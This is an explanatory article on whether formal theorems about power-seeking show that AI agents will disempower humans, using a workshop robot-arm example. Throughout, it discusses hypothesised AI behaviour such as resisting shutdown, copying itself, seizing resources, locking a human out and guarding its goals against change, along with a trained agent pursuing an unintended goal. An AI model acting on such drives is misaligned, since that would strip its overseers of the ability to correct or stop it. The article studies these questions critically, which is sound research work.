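# Do Formal Results on Power-Seeking Show That AI Agents Will Disempower Humans?

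## What does it mean to say that power-seeking AI will disempower humans?

In AI safety research, power-seeking means an AI agent's attempts to gain or keep whatever would help it achieve its goals, such as money, computing hardware, access to other machines, or its own continued operation. Since 2008, several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that capable AI agents will tend to seek power whatever their goals are, and that humans may lose control of their future as a result. Others have tried to prove part of the argument mathematically. The best-known theorems, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, show roughly that keeping options open serves most goals an agent might have better than closing them off.

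Those theorems describe one agent alone in its environment, but the claim that AI will disempower humans involves at least two parties, one of which loses power. Inferring the claim from the theorems therefore requires further assumptions, and whether the inference holds depends heavily on what "power" means at each step.

### One agent, then two

An agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve goals. For example, an AI agent might run a robot arm in a workshop it shares with a human carpenter. The workshop is always in some state: the arm is waiting, has fetched timber or is off, or a finished chair, shelf or toy boat is on the bench. The formal models represent a goal as a reward function, which gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state.

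Suppose the chair earns 1 at every step it stands on the bench, and every other state earns 0. The arm starts out waiting, takes one step to fetch timber and another to build the chair, so its rewards run 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards the later they come: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, the chair-building policy is worth

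γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ² / (1 − γ) = 0.81 / 0.1 = 8.1

This policy is optimal because no other policy gets more reward. If the carpenter turns the arm off at the start, the total reward is 0. The optimal policy therefore keeps the arm running, even though nobody wrote the switch into the reward function. The same holds if the 1 moves from the chair to the shelf or the boat. The agent does best by shutting down only if the 1 goes to the "off" state. So staying on is optimal for three of these four goals. Turner and colleagues count "most goals" in much the same way, over all the goals that result from swapping rewards among states.

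The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The carpenter appears only as a part of the environment that may reach for the switch. The model has no measure of how well she is doing, so it cannot represent a loss to her.

For that one needs a game, in which each player has a reward of its own that depends on what all of them do. Say the workshop holds ten planks, and the AI and the carpenter each decide whether to share or to grab. Some planks break whenever anyone grabs. The AI's planks come first in each cell:

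| | Carpenter shares | Carpenter grabs |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| AI grabs | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The only equilibrium here is for both players to grab, which leaves each with 3 planks instead of the 5 each would get by sharing. If grabbing were more destructive, so that a lone grabber got 4 planks instead of 8, sharing would be an equilibrium too, because neither player would give up 5 planks for 4. The planks are equally useful in both versions, and only the destructiveness of grabbing differs.

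### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) opened a conference paper with a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being shut down, try to copy itself onto other computers, and take resources regardless of who got hurt. It would resist shutdown because a robot that is off plays no chess, which is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard of success. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) listed space, time, free energy and matter as resources, and observed that having more of them helps an agent achieve almost any goal. He also expected agents to protect their goals from change. If an agent that loves books let someone rewrite it to burn them, it would end up working against everything it now wants.

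Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", which the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. That qualification is easy to overlook. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the case for self-protection to a single conditional about chess and the off switch. The conditional is hard to fault for an agent that wants only to play good chess, but we can infer less from it about an agent that also cares about obeying its owner.

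The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence would not by itself make an agent benevolent.

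Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies only to agents whose final goals extend some way into the future. Software that can copy itself may not care whether any particular copy survives, and keeping its goals intact matters more to such an agent than survival. But an agent might still change its own goals, for instance to make a promise credible. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

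### Power to, and power over

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in either Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's. Later writers introduced it as a general term for survival, resources, information and so on. The term is convenient, but it covers at least three different things.

One sense of "power" is the ability to reach one's own goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the word for roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. Tarsney defines it more exactly, so that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. On this definition, survival adds power almost trivially, because a destroyed agent can only do nothing, while a surviving agent can either do nothing or act. The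 formal measure used by Turner and colleagues, POWER, belongs to the same family. It is the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent can do from a given state.

Control of resources differs from that ability, though it is usually a means to it. Another kind of power is power over others, which political theorists roughly define as being able to get people to do what they otherwise would not. If the workshop AI learns to sharpen the saw, it can build more, and so can the carpenter. If it fills its own rack with the last planks, it gains a resource at her expense. If it controls the lock on the door and decides when she may work, it has power over her.

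Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows how an argument can switch from one of these meanings to another. Power over someone has what he calls a dual nature, because a party that holds it illegitimately thereby disempowers another. Legitimate power over people need not disempower them, and his example is a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its good. The ability to achieve things has no such dual nature. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and the patients gain as well. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power in the sense of ability. It is therefore invalid to argue that AI will gain power, that one party's power is another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose, because the argument uses "power" in two senses.

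Bales does not conclude that humans are safe. An AI agent might seek power over people in order to use their labour or stop them from interfering. It might also gather resources that people need, or change its surroundings in ways that make it harder for them to live well. Each of these is a further claim about the world that could be false.

### What humans could lose

Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter, company and some purpose. Disenfranchisement is the loss of the influence that humanity would otherwise have had over the direction of civilisation. One kind can occur without another. For example, an AI that employed people at good wages might shape much of what they did without incapacitating anyone.

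Losses of each kind also differ in extent. The carpenter may lose one shelf of the timber store or the whole workshop, and human disempowerment may likewise range from mild to what Bales calls radical. Duration matters as much. Bales imagines an AI system that is strong enough to control humans but still needs their labour or worries about what they might do. Once neither is true, it might leave people alone, and the disempowerment would have been temporary.

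Whether humans count as disempowered also depends on what their loss is compared with. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humans may have lost nothing compared with what people have today, but they have lost almost everything compared with the AI systems, or with the influence they could have had over the galaxy. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement but concedes that some would not call it disempowerment, and he leaves the question of wording partly open. A forecast that "humans will be disempowered" therefore means little unless forecasters specify which of these outcomes they mean. According to Bales, the most radical outcomes require extremely strong assumptions about how powerful AI becomes.

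### Carlsmith's argument in six premises

Carlsmith gives the most careful statement of the case for worry. He asks about catastrophe by 2070 and assesses each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. The short labels come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer real power (research, strategy, hacking, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans.
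2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build systems of this sort that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects. Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total as a threshold.
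5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: this loss destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of the first premise at about 65% and that of all the premises being true together at about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls these estimates rough and unstable.

Theorems about power could help mainly with premises 3 and 4. As Thorstad explains, writers defend Power-Seeking by saying that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and they defend Alignment Difficulty by saying that it is hard to find a useful goal for which power would *not* be valuable. A theorem might settle either claim. A result about shutdown could also lend some support to premise 5, against the objection that people would just switch the system off. The first two premises are matters of engineering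 and economics, and the last is largely a judgement of value. Even where the theorems are relevant, they don't fully match the argument, because many of them concern optimal policies, whereas Carlsmith deliberately avoids assuming that AI systems maximise anything. He assumes only that they plan roughly as a person plans a trip from New York to San Francisco.

### Useful, pursued, pursued to catastrophe

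Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis joined with the word "implying", and adds a third. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, including power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they will pursue them to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

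Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help with many of his goals, and he is glad to receive a salary. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. So an agent can think power is useful and still want only a little of it.

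The other side replies that an artificial agent need not share any of those scruples, and that more of a useful thing is usually more useful. This reply is strongest for goals with no natural stopping point. Bales contrasts a trading system meant to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means, with one meant to give advice on a single trade within the next minute. The first system might never have enough. He regards it as an unsettled empirical question whether AI systems will have such open-ended goals.

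Some arguments go from Goal Realization to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit in one step. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung summarises his reasoning by saying that because disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, AI with such goals will try to do it. That step also requires an account of what else the agent cares about and what it would lose by trying.

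### From a theorem to a lasting loss

In the workshop example, the inference starts from a theorem that, for most reward functions, the AI does better with the switch on and plenty of timber. It also requires that the AI somebody actually trains has a goal of that kind. Thorstad doubts that the theorems predict much, because training does not pick goals at random. But Tarsney describes the worry that if a tendency is the default, it may be hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed it.

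Next, the AI's gain has to leave the carpenter worse off. It will if there are only ten planks, but it may not if the AI can find a new source of wood, just as a better mining technique can leave everyone with more metal. The attempt must also be better for the AI than the deal it could have had instead, given the planks that would be broken and the chance that she fights back. Whether these conditions hold depends on both the AI and the carpenter, and a reward function for the AI alone doesn't contain that information.

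Then the attempt has to succeed. For AI and humanity at large, Bales says success depends on whether AI systems become much more capable than people at the relevant tasks, whether they outnumber people, and how much control people hand over voluntarily. He warns against treating his list of conditions as a strict checklist, because radical disempowerment could happen even if some are false and might not happen even if all are true. Still, any single route becomes less likely with each uncertain step. If five steps follow the theorem and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all five hold is about 33%.

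Finally, the carpenter must be unable to get her workshop back. Carlsmith fears that humans might not recover because an agent that had taken power to reach its goals would have the same reason to keep it, and would work against anyone who tried to undo the damage. He contrasts this with nuclear accidents, after which contamination is hard to clean up but nobody is trying to stop the cleanup.

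## What do the theorems prove about a single agent?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published 2021) responds to critics who objected that arguments like Omohundro's and Bostrom's project human instincts onto machines. Without assuming any such instincts, Turner and colleagues fixed an environment, varied the goal, and studied what the best behaviour looks like for most goals. To do this, they needed a numerical measure of how much power an agent has in a given state and an exact definition of "most goals".

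### A number for power

The number is POWER, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word. The optimal value of a state, V*, is the total discounted reward that an agent collects from that state onwards if it follows the best policy for its goal. With R(s) as the reward for the state s itself, the definition is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there and can't change it. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ rescales these weights so that they add up to 1. POWER is therefore an average reward per step, from the next step onwards, for an agent that acts optimally.

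In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent can shut down for good, go left, or go right. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. If the shutdown state has reward x, an agent there gets x at every step, so V* is x/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first x leaves γx/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves x. The average of x is 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2.

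On the right, the agent can move between two neighbouring states and stay in either forever. From either state, it can collect the larger of the two rewards at every step from the next one on. The larger of two such draws averages 2/3, so each state has a POWER of 2/3. If the agent can reach n states within one step and stay in any of them forever, POWER is n/(n + 1), so the second state raises POWER by 1/6 and the tenth by only 1/110.

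The left-hand side falls in between, with a POWER of about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. On that side, the agent can stay in one state or alternate between it and a neighbour where it cannot stay, so an agent that prefers the neighbour can occupy it only every other step.

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. The measure also assumes that the agent finds the best policy, however hard it is to find. A lottery player could in principle choose the winning number, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues imagine a state from which an agent can reach three final states, but all except two of an astronomical number of actions lead to the same one. With uniform rewards, its POWER is 3/4. A state from which two final states are both easy to reach has a POWER of only 2/3, although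 an agent that cannot find the rare actions is better off in this second state. Turner and colleagues define a variant of POWER for such agents, based on the policies the agent actually knows.

Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, also describes an agent's control over its future. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about what it will observe n steps later. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in that time. Someone has to choose n, whereas POWER uses the agent's existing discount factor. Turner and colleagues also give two environments with equal empowerment but different POWER. The agent can choose its earlier and later states independently in only one of them.

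### Separating what an agent can do from what it wants

Comparing two states for many goals at once is easier if we describe the agent's options without mentioning any goal. A policy's visit distribution lists the total discounted time the policy spends in each state, starting from a given state. For the chair-building arm with γ = 0.9, the list is 1 for waiting, 0.9 for holding timber, 8.1 for the finished chair, and 0 for everything else. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 here, because total discounted time is the same for every policy. A policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward. With a reward of 1 for the chair and 0 elsewhere, the value is 8.1, as before.

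From the visit distributions available at its starting state, an agent chooses one that scores highest for its goal. Some distributions are never the only best choice, whatever the goal. Alternating between the two states on the right produces one of these, since staying in the better state scores at least as high. The proofs can omit such distributions.

A large menu contains a copy of a small one if swapping some pairs of states turns every item on the small menu into an item on the large one. For instance, swapping the shutdown state with one of the two states on the right turns "stay off forever" into "stay in that state forever", which is one of the items on the right-hand menu.

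### Counting goals

The same swaps can be applied to a reward function by exchanging the rewards it assigns to two or more states. The reward functions produced by all possible swaps form its orbit, and "most goals" in the theorems means most of the reward functions in an orbit.

The workshop gives a small example. Leave out the toy boat, so that the arm can end up off, with a finished chair, or with a finished shelf. Assume it is so far-sighted that only the final state matters. The rewards 5, 2 and 0 can go to the three final states in six ways:

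| Off | Chair | Shelf | Best final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | Off |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | Chair |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | Chair |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | Shelf |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | Shelf |

Staying on is best for four of the six goals. Swapping the rewards of "off" and "chair" turns each of the two goals that favour shutdown into one that favours the chair. The two goals that favour the shelf are left unmatched.

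The general proof works the same way. Let A be the small menu and B the large one that contains a copy of it, and let best_A(R) be the highest score of any item on A under the goal R. Suppose R favours the small menu, so best_A(R) is greater than best_B(R). Let R′ be the goal after the swap.

- Every item on A has a copy on B. Under R′ the copy scores exactly what the original scored under R, so best_B(R′) is at least best_A(R).
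- Swapping twice puts everything back. Under R′ each item on A therefore scores what its copy on B scored under R, so best_A(R′) is at most best_B(R).

Together these give

best_A(R′) ≤ best_B(R) < best_A(R) ≤ best_B(R′)

and so R′ favours the large menu. Two different goals never turn into the same goal, because reversing the swap recovers the original. Each goal that favours A thus has its own partner that favours B. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit, which the larger menu cannot lose.

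The theorems apply to probability distributions over goals. A single known goal is the special case in which one reward function has all the probability. If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions, at every discount factor.

"Most" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. At least as many members of every orbit must favour the larger menu as favour the smaller one, so a tie is enough. For example, a goal that gives every state the same reward is alone in its orbit and favours neither menu. If the larger menu has an extra item that is the sole best choice for some goal, then in some orbits more members favour the larger menu than the smaller one. This includes every case where the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The theorem doesn't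 establish the size of the majority, and it weights all members of an orbit equally, however likely people are to build an agent with each goal.

The comparison also covers only two states at a time. The right-hand state has more POWER than the left-hand one for most distributions, and the left-hand one has more than shutdown for most distributions. These may be different majorities, so it does not follow that the whole ranking holds for most distributions.

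### Keeping options open

More POWER in a state does not by itself mean that the agent will go there, so Turner and colleagues also compare actions. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right, and the options after going right include a copy of the options after going left. If the agent cannot return to the fork after going left, then going right leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions. And if the agent can enter the two regions beyond the fork only by going left or right there, then going right is optimal at least as often as going left for most distributions. Both results hold for every discount factor. In a room with a vase, they suggest that optimal policies tend not to smash the vase immediately, since the agent can still break it later.

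The symmetry this needs is hard to find, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, because the copy has to match the original step for step. Even in the workshop, the arm can be off after one step but needs two to build a chair, so no swap of states turns "off forever" into "chair forever". The extra step can change what the agent does. Suppose "off" has a reward of 0.95, the chair 1, and everything else 0. With γ = 0.9, being off from the first step is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 and building the chair is worth 8.1, so the arm does better by shutting down. With γ = 0.99, the figures are about 94 and 98, so it builds the chair.

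Optimal policies don't necessarily seek POWER, as Turner and colleagues prove with a counterexample. In a small environment with uniform rewards and a discount factor approaching 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The action that leads to less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3. The state with more POWER gives access to everything the other does and more, but the additional access is useless for most goals, so going there is a detour. POWER is an average over goals, so large gains for a few goals can raise it even when there is no gain for most.

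This cannot happen at a fork where the two branches lead to entirely separate sets of long-run futures and one set contains a copy of the other. There, the action that leads to more POWER also tends to be optimal, at least for an agent that cares only about the long run. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

### Avoiding shutdown

The shutdown theorem removes the timing problem by having the agent maximise average reward over an endless future instead of discounted reward. Anything temporary then has no effect on the average, and only the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state matters. An agent that ends up with a finished chair spends all of its long-run time in that state, whether the chair took two steps or two thousand to build.

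The theorem then compares two sets of long-run futures. Suppose one set contains a copy of the other, and neither shares any states with those remaining futures that could be uniquely best for some goal. Then for most goals, the optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. A corollary covers any single state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever in some other state, then for most goals it will do at least as well by ending up somewhere other than the first. If there are three or more such states, the majority is strict for at least some orbits.

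The corollary applies to a robot idling on one particular spot in the middle of a room just as it applies to shutdown. It implies that optimal robots tend not to stay on that spot, though they may well cross it. Shutdown differs because an agent cannot leave it, so an agent that is going to end up elsewhere must never enter the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues use this fact to get from a claim about where agents finish to a claim about what they avoid.

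"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses Pac-Man as an illustration. The example keeps the rules of movement and the ghosts but drops the usual score, and it puts the player where going left means immediate death. Going left leads to one "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run futures. Avoiding left is therefore better for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the real score.

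With one more assumption, we can calculate the probability that shutdown is best. Suppose the agent will settle in one of n + 1 lasting states, one of which is shutdown, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1). In the workshop with a chair, a shelf and a boat, n is 3 and the probability is a quarter, as in the earlier count. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it is 1%.

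The figure depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the modeller distinguishes ten ways for the arm to be off, according to where the tools are lying, but still only three products. By the same theorem, shutdown in some form is then best for most goals, ten out of thirteen. The argument is stronger for Pac-Man because a living player really can do much more than a dead one. It seems plausible that a real AI agent can also do much more while running than when shut down, but this depends on its environment, and somebody has to establish it before applying the theorem.

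The proof also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can see which one it is in. The agent must follow an optimal policy, although Turner and colleagues remark that even superhuman policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. It must also have some way to avoid shutdown, because it gains nothing by resisting a shutdown that will happen whatever it does. The proof covers only average reward. The comparisons of POWER carry over to discount factors close enough to 1, because POWER changes continuously with the discount factor, but Turner and colleagues left the corresponding step for optimal policies to later work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis (2022), extends the results to many decision procedures that are not optimal.

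### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney wanted a version that assumes less about goals. In an MDP the agent adds up discounted rewards over time, and many conceivable goals don't have that form. He uses finite decision trees instead, in which the agent makes choices, chance events occur, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises expected utility. Any complete plan for the tree leads to a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. A situation is as good for an agent as the best lottery it can still get from there.

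Instead of orbits, Tarsney uses a "random agent" to represent complete ignorance about an agent's final goals. Its utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the distribution, every region of possible utility functions has positive probability, and total indifference between all outcomes has probability zero. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

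He then asks how well a ranking of situations predicts what a random agent will choose. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the higher-ranked one is more likely, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case this has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Here is how his four definitions of "more power" fare:

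| Relation | One situation gives more power than another if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all the same lotteries and some others | Strict |
| Interiority | its set of lotteries surrounds the other set on every side | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | it offers all the same lotteries and some others, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | its set of lotteries surrounds the other set on every side, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

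Inclusion is only strictly convergent, because a particular agent may not want any of the extra lotteries. For some utility functions, though, the extra lotteries are the best available, and those functions have positive probability, which is enough for strict convergence. Interiority gives a stronger result, because whatever the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set, it can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and still have a lottery from the larger set. Such an agent will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome for the more powerful position.

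Tarsney argues that several familiar instrumental goals fit these definitions. An agent that receives free information can always ignore it and act as it would have without it, so information never removes a lottery from the agent's set. This is close to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Money, energy and computing hardware come close to interiority if they help with every goal, though he admits that this idealises quite a lot. Hardly any real choice fits inclusion or interiority exactly, since most actions close off something that another action would have left open.

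Relabelling the outcomes makes more situations comparable, much as swapping states does in an MDP, but the option that gives more power is then not always the one an agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney describes an agent that can go up or down. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. Yet a random agent is equally likely to go up or down. Outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, and agents with the opposite preference go down. The second lower lottery only helps agents that would have gone down anyway.

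Permuted interiority rules out ties of this kind but does not make the choice certain. Suppose one situation offers only a 90% chance of outcome 1, with 5% each for the other two. Another offers a small range of lotteries on all sides of a 90% chance of outcome 2. The range gives more power, but an agent that cares mostly about outcome 1 will turn it down. (Tarsney's own example of this uses a set of lotteries that has no interior under his definition, so it doesn't quite work, but the claim is correct.)

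### Why no complete ranking is possible

All four relations leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that no single number for power can fill these gaps. This rules out, for example, the highest probability that the agent could give to an event, averaged over all events.

His proof compares two kinds of power and shows that the better one depends on the agent's preferences. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

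Suppose first that the agent is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three of the outcomes and 0 for the fourth. Striking out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting an outcome gives it at most 5/6. Now suppose it is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest. Striking out a bad outcome gives it 1/3, while boosting the good one gives it 1/2. In both cases, any of the four outcomes could equally well be the exceptional one, so swapping outcomes doesn't change these expected utilities.

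A distribution must give every region of utility functions some probability, so it can't contain only easy-to-please agents. But it can consist almost entirely of them, in which case a random agent will almost certainly choose to strike out an outcome. It can also consist almost entirely of hard-to-please agents, in which case a random agent will almost certainly choose to boost. A complete ranking must place one situation at least as high as the other, and either way it will be wrong about the agent's choice under some distribution. So no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent.

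POWER has the same problem. It gives every state a number only after someone has chosen a distribution over goals, and the detour example shows that the number can be misleading even then. We need to know something about how an agent got its goals to predict whether it will want insurance against the worst outcomes or a better chance at the best ones. Tarsney adds that the gaps matter less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

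### Other people as part of the environment

As in the first workshop model, the carpenter is only part of the environment, so she has no POWER of her own. The arm counts as avoiding shutdown whether it persuades her to leave it running or locks her out of the workshop, although only locking her out does her any obvious harm.

Turner and colleagues infer from the shutdown theorem that agents which maximise average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them, if that is physically possible. This is fairly close to what they proved. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment, but they write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They cite earlier two-player studies in which an agent that minimised a human's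 empowerment behaved as an adversary and agents that maximised it were helpful. The researchers in those studies built the effect on the human into the agent's objective, so the results don't show how an agent that pursues POWER for itself would affect the human.

In his thesis, Turner goes further and argues informally that if people misspecify the objectives of agents that seek resources, those agents will compete with humans and take resources from them, because resources are limited. This argument assumes that the agents' goals conflict with ours and that resources are limited. Both assumptions may well be true, but he adds them to the theorems as premises.

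Tarsney's definition of power also leaves the matter open. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings anyone proposed. Each can bring about any outcome with certainty, so each has absolute power over the pizza without anyone losing power. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, because an agent can then be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves for future work the question of when this makes disempowering others a convergent instrumental goal.

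## Do theorems about most goals predict what trained AI systems will do?

A theorem about most goals can predict what trained systems will do only if training is about as likely to produce one goal as another. In the workshop, three of the four goals favour keeping the arm on. Suppose a training method gives 97 arms in 100 the goal that favours shutdown, and each of the other three goals to one arm. Three of the four goals still favour staying on, but only 3% of the arms have one of them. A worse training method could give every arm one of those three goals, and the theorem would be true in both cases.

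Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI agents, but a forecast must account for what those people will choose and how well their choices will work. Unless we account for both, he argues, we learn at most that designers should use some judgment.

Turner and colleagues also left it to later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Two follow-up papers have partly done this.

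### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced the optimal policy with any procedure that takes a setting as input and returns the probability of each outcome. The setting can be a reward function but doesn't have to be. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if rearranging its setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

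In one of their examples, a Pac-Man player can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. The player's setting is a number from 1 to 6. On a 1 it runs into the ghost, and on any other number it goes for the fruit. This player isn't maximising anything, but swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers redirects it from the ghost to the fruit, and five settings lead to fruit for every one that leads to the ghost. A player that runs into the ghost on every number isn't retargetable, because no swap changes what it does.

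In general, let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n ways of rearranging its settings that meet these conditions:

- Each rearrangement turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.
- The result is always a setting that the modeller allows.
- Different rearrangements never turn settings that favour A into the same new setting.

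Suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. Each of the n rearrangements produces k settings that favour B, and all nk of these are distinct, so at least nk settings favour B, which is the main theorem. Excluding ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the settings in every orbit therefore favour B.

The theorem covers learners that make mistakes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider a learner that tries out first actions, estimates the reward from each, and settles on the one with the highest estimate. The estimates may be wrong after only a few trials, but the learner is still 4-retargetable from climbing down to the other four actions. So for every reward function that makes it more likely to climb down than to do something else, at least four have the opposite effect.

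The prediction depends on whether the swaps redirect first actions or final outcomes. Suppose climbing down is the only way to survive. A count over first actions then favours death, because the four other actions all lead to it, while a count over final outcomes favours survival, because a living player can reach many more of them. A forecaster therefore has to know whether training can redirect an agent's immediate actions or their long-run results. Turner and Tadepalli find the first case less worrying, but also less useful to anyone who wants an AI agent to get things done.

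Changing the reward changes where a trained player ends up only if the training algorithm is capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli imagine rewarding the player at the end of the game for the items it holds, say 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. DQN, an early algorithm for training neural networks to play Atari games, can't train a player to leave the first room, so swapping these rewards won't send the player elsewhere. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms. If it trains a player to stay in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword in another room, so swapping their rewards sends the player out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are often more retargetable, meaning that changing the reward can redirect the agents they train. They expect sufficiently advanced training to produce agents that seek power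 in the real world, for most settings of the reward function.

Their theorem doesn't require agents to be optimal, but it still gives every setting in an orbit equal weight. It also applies to procedures that have no goals, such as a player that picks its final screen at random. That player will probably leave the first room, because there are far more screens outside it than inside. If that counts as a tendency to seek power, it results more from the layout of the game than from the player. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that people will build AI agents that seek power over the world. The results are also no cause for concern if an agent's goals match human interests, as when people want a mapmaking robot to keep itself running.

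### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) keep the assumption that an agent acts optimally for its goal, but use its training to narrow down what that goal could be. They divide the environment's states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in the visited states were optimal. The agent may have learned any of these goals, including ones its trainers never intended, because they all lead to the same behaviour in training.

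In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were both goals that fit this training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

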